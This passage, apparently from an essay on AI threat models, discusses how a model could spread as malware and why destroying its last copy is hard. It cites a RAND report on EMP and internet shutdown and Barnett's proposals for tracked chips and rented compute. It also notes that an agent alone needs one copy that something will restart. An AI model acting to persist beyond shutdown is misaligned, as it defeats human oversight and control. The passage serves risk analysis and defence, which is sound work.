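The same five chances can therefore give almost any answer from very unlikely to even odds. The real numbers are unknown, though the first condition is already met for open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which deals with hidden instructions in AI agents, warns against treating separately demonstrated parts of an attack as proof of the whole, and that warning applies here too. But multiplying the chances as if they were independent can make the danger look much too small.

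Anthropic's results suggest that the conflict between size and skill is currently the main obstacle. If a small model became good enough to run the whole process on ordinary gaming computers, that obstacle would largely disappear, and several of the other conditions would also become easier to meet.

### The last copy

Destroying every copy of a widespread model could require extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, or shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding. The CeSIA essay argues that a long internet shutdown would starve cities, since deliveries depend on the internet.

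Complete removal is even harder when a person is involved. Someone who keeps the files on a disconnected drive can wait until everyone has cleaned their machines, then release the malware again. An agent acting alone has to leave at least one copy where something will restart it.

But defenders can prevent most of the harm without finding every copy, because a model's files do nothing until a processor runs them. Barnett recommends fitting new AI chips with tamper-resistant location tracking and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These proposals are meant to help governments restrain AI development, but they would also leave malware with fewer unmonitored computers to run on. They would do much less about malware running on the gaming computers that people already have at home.
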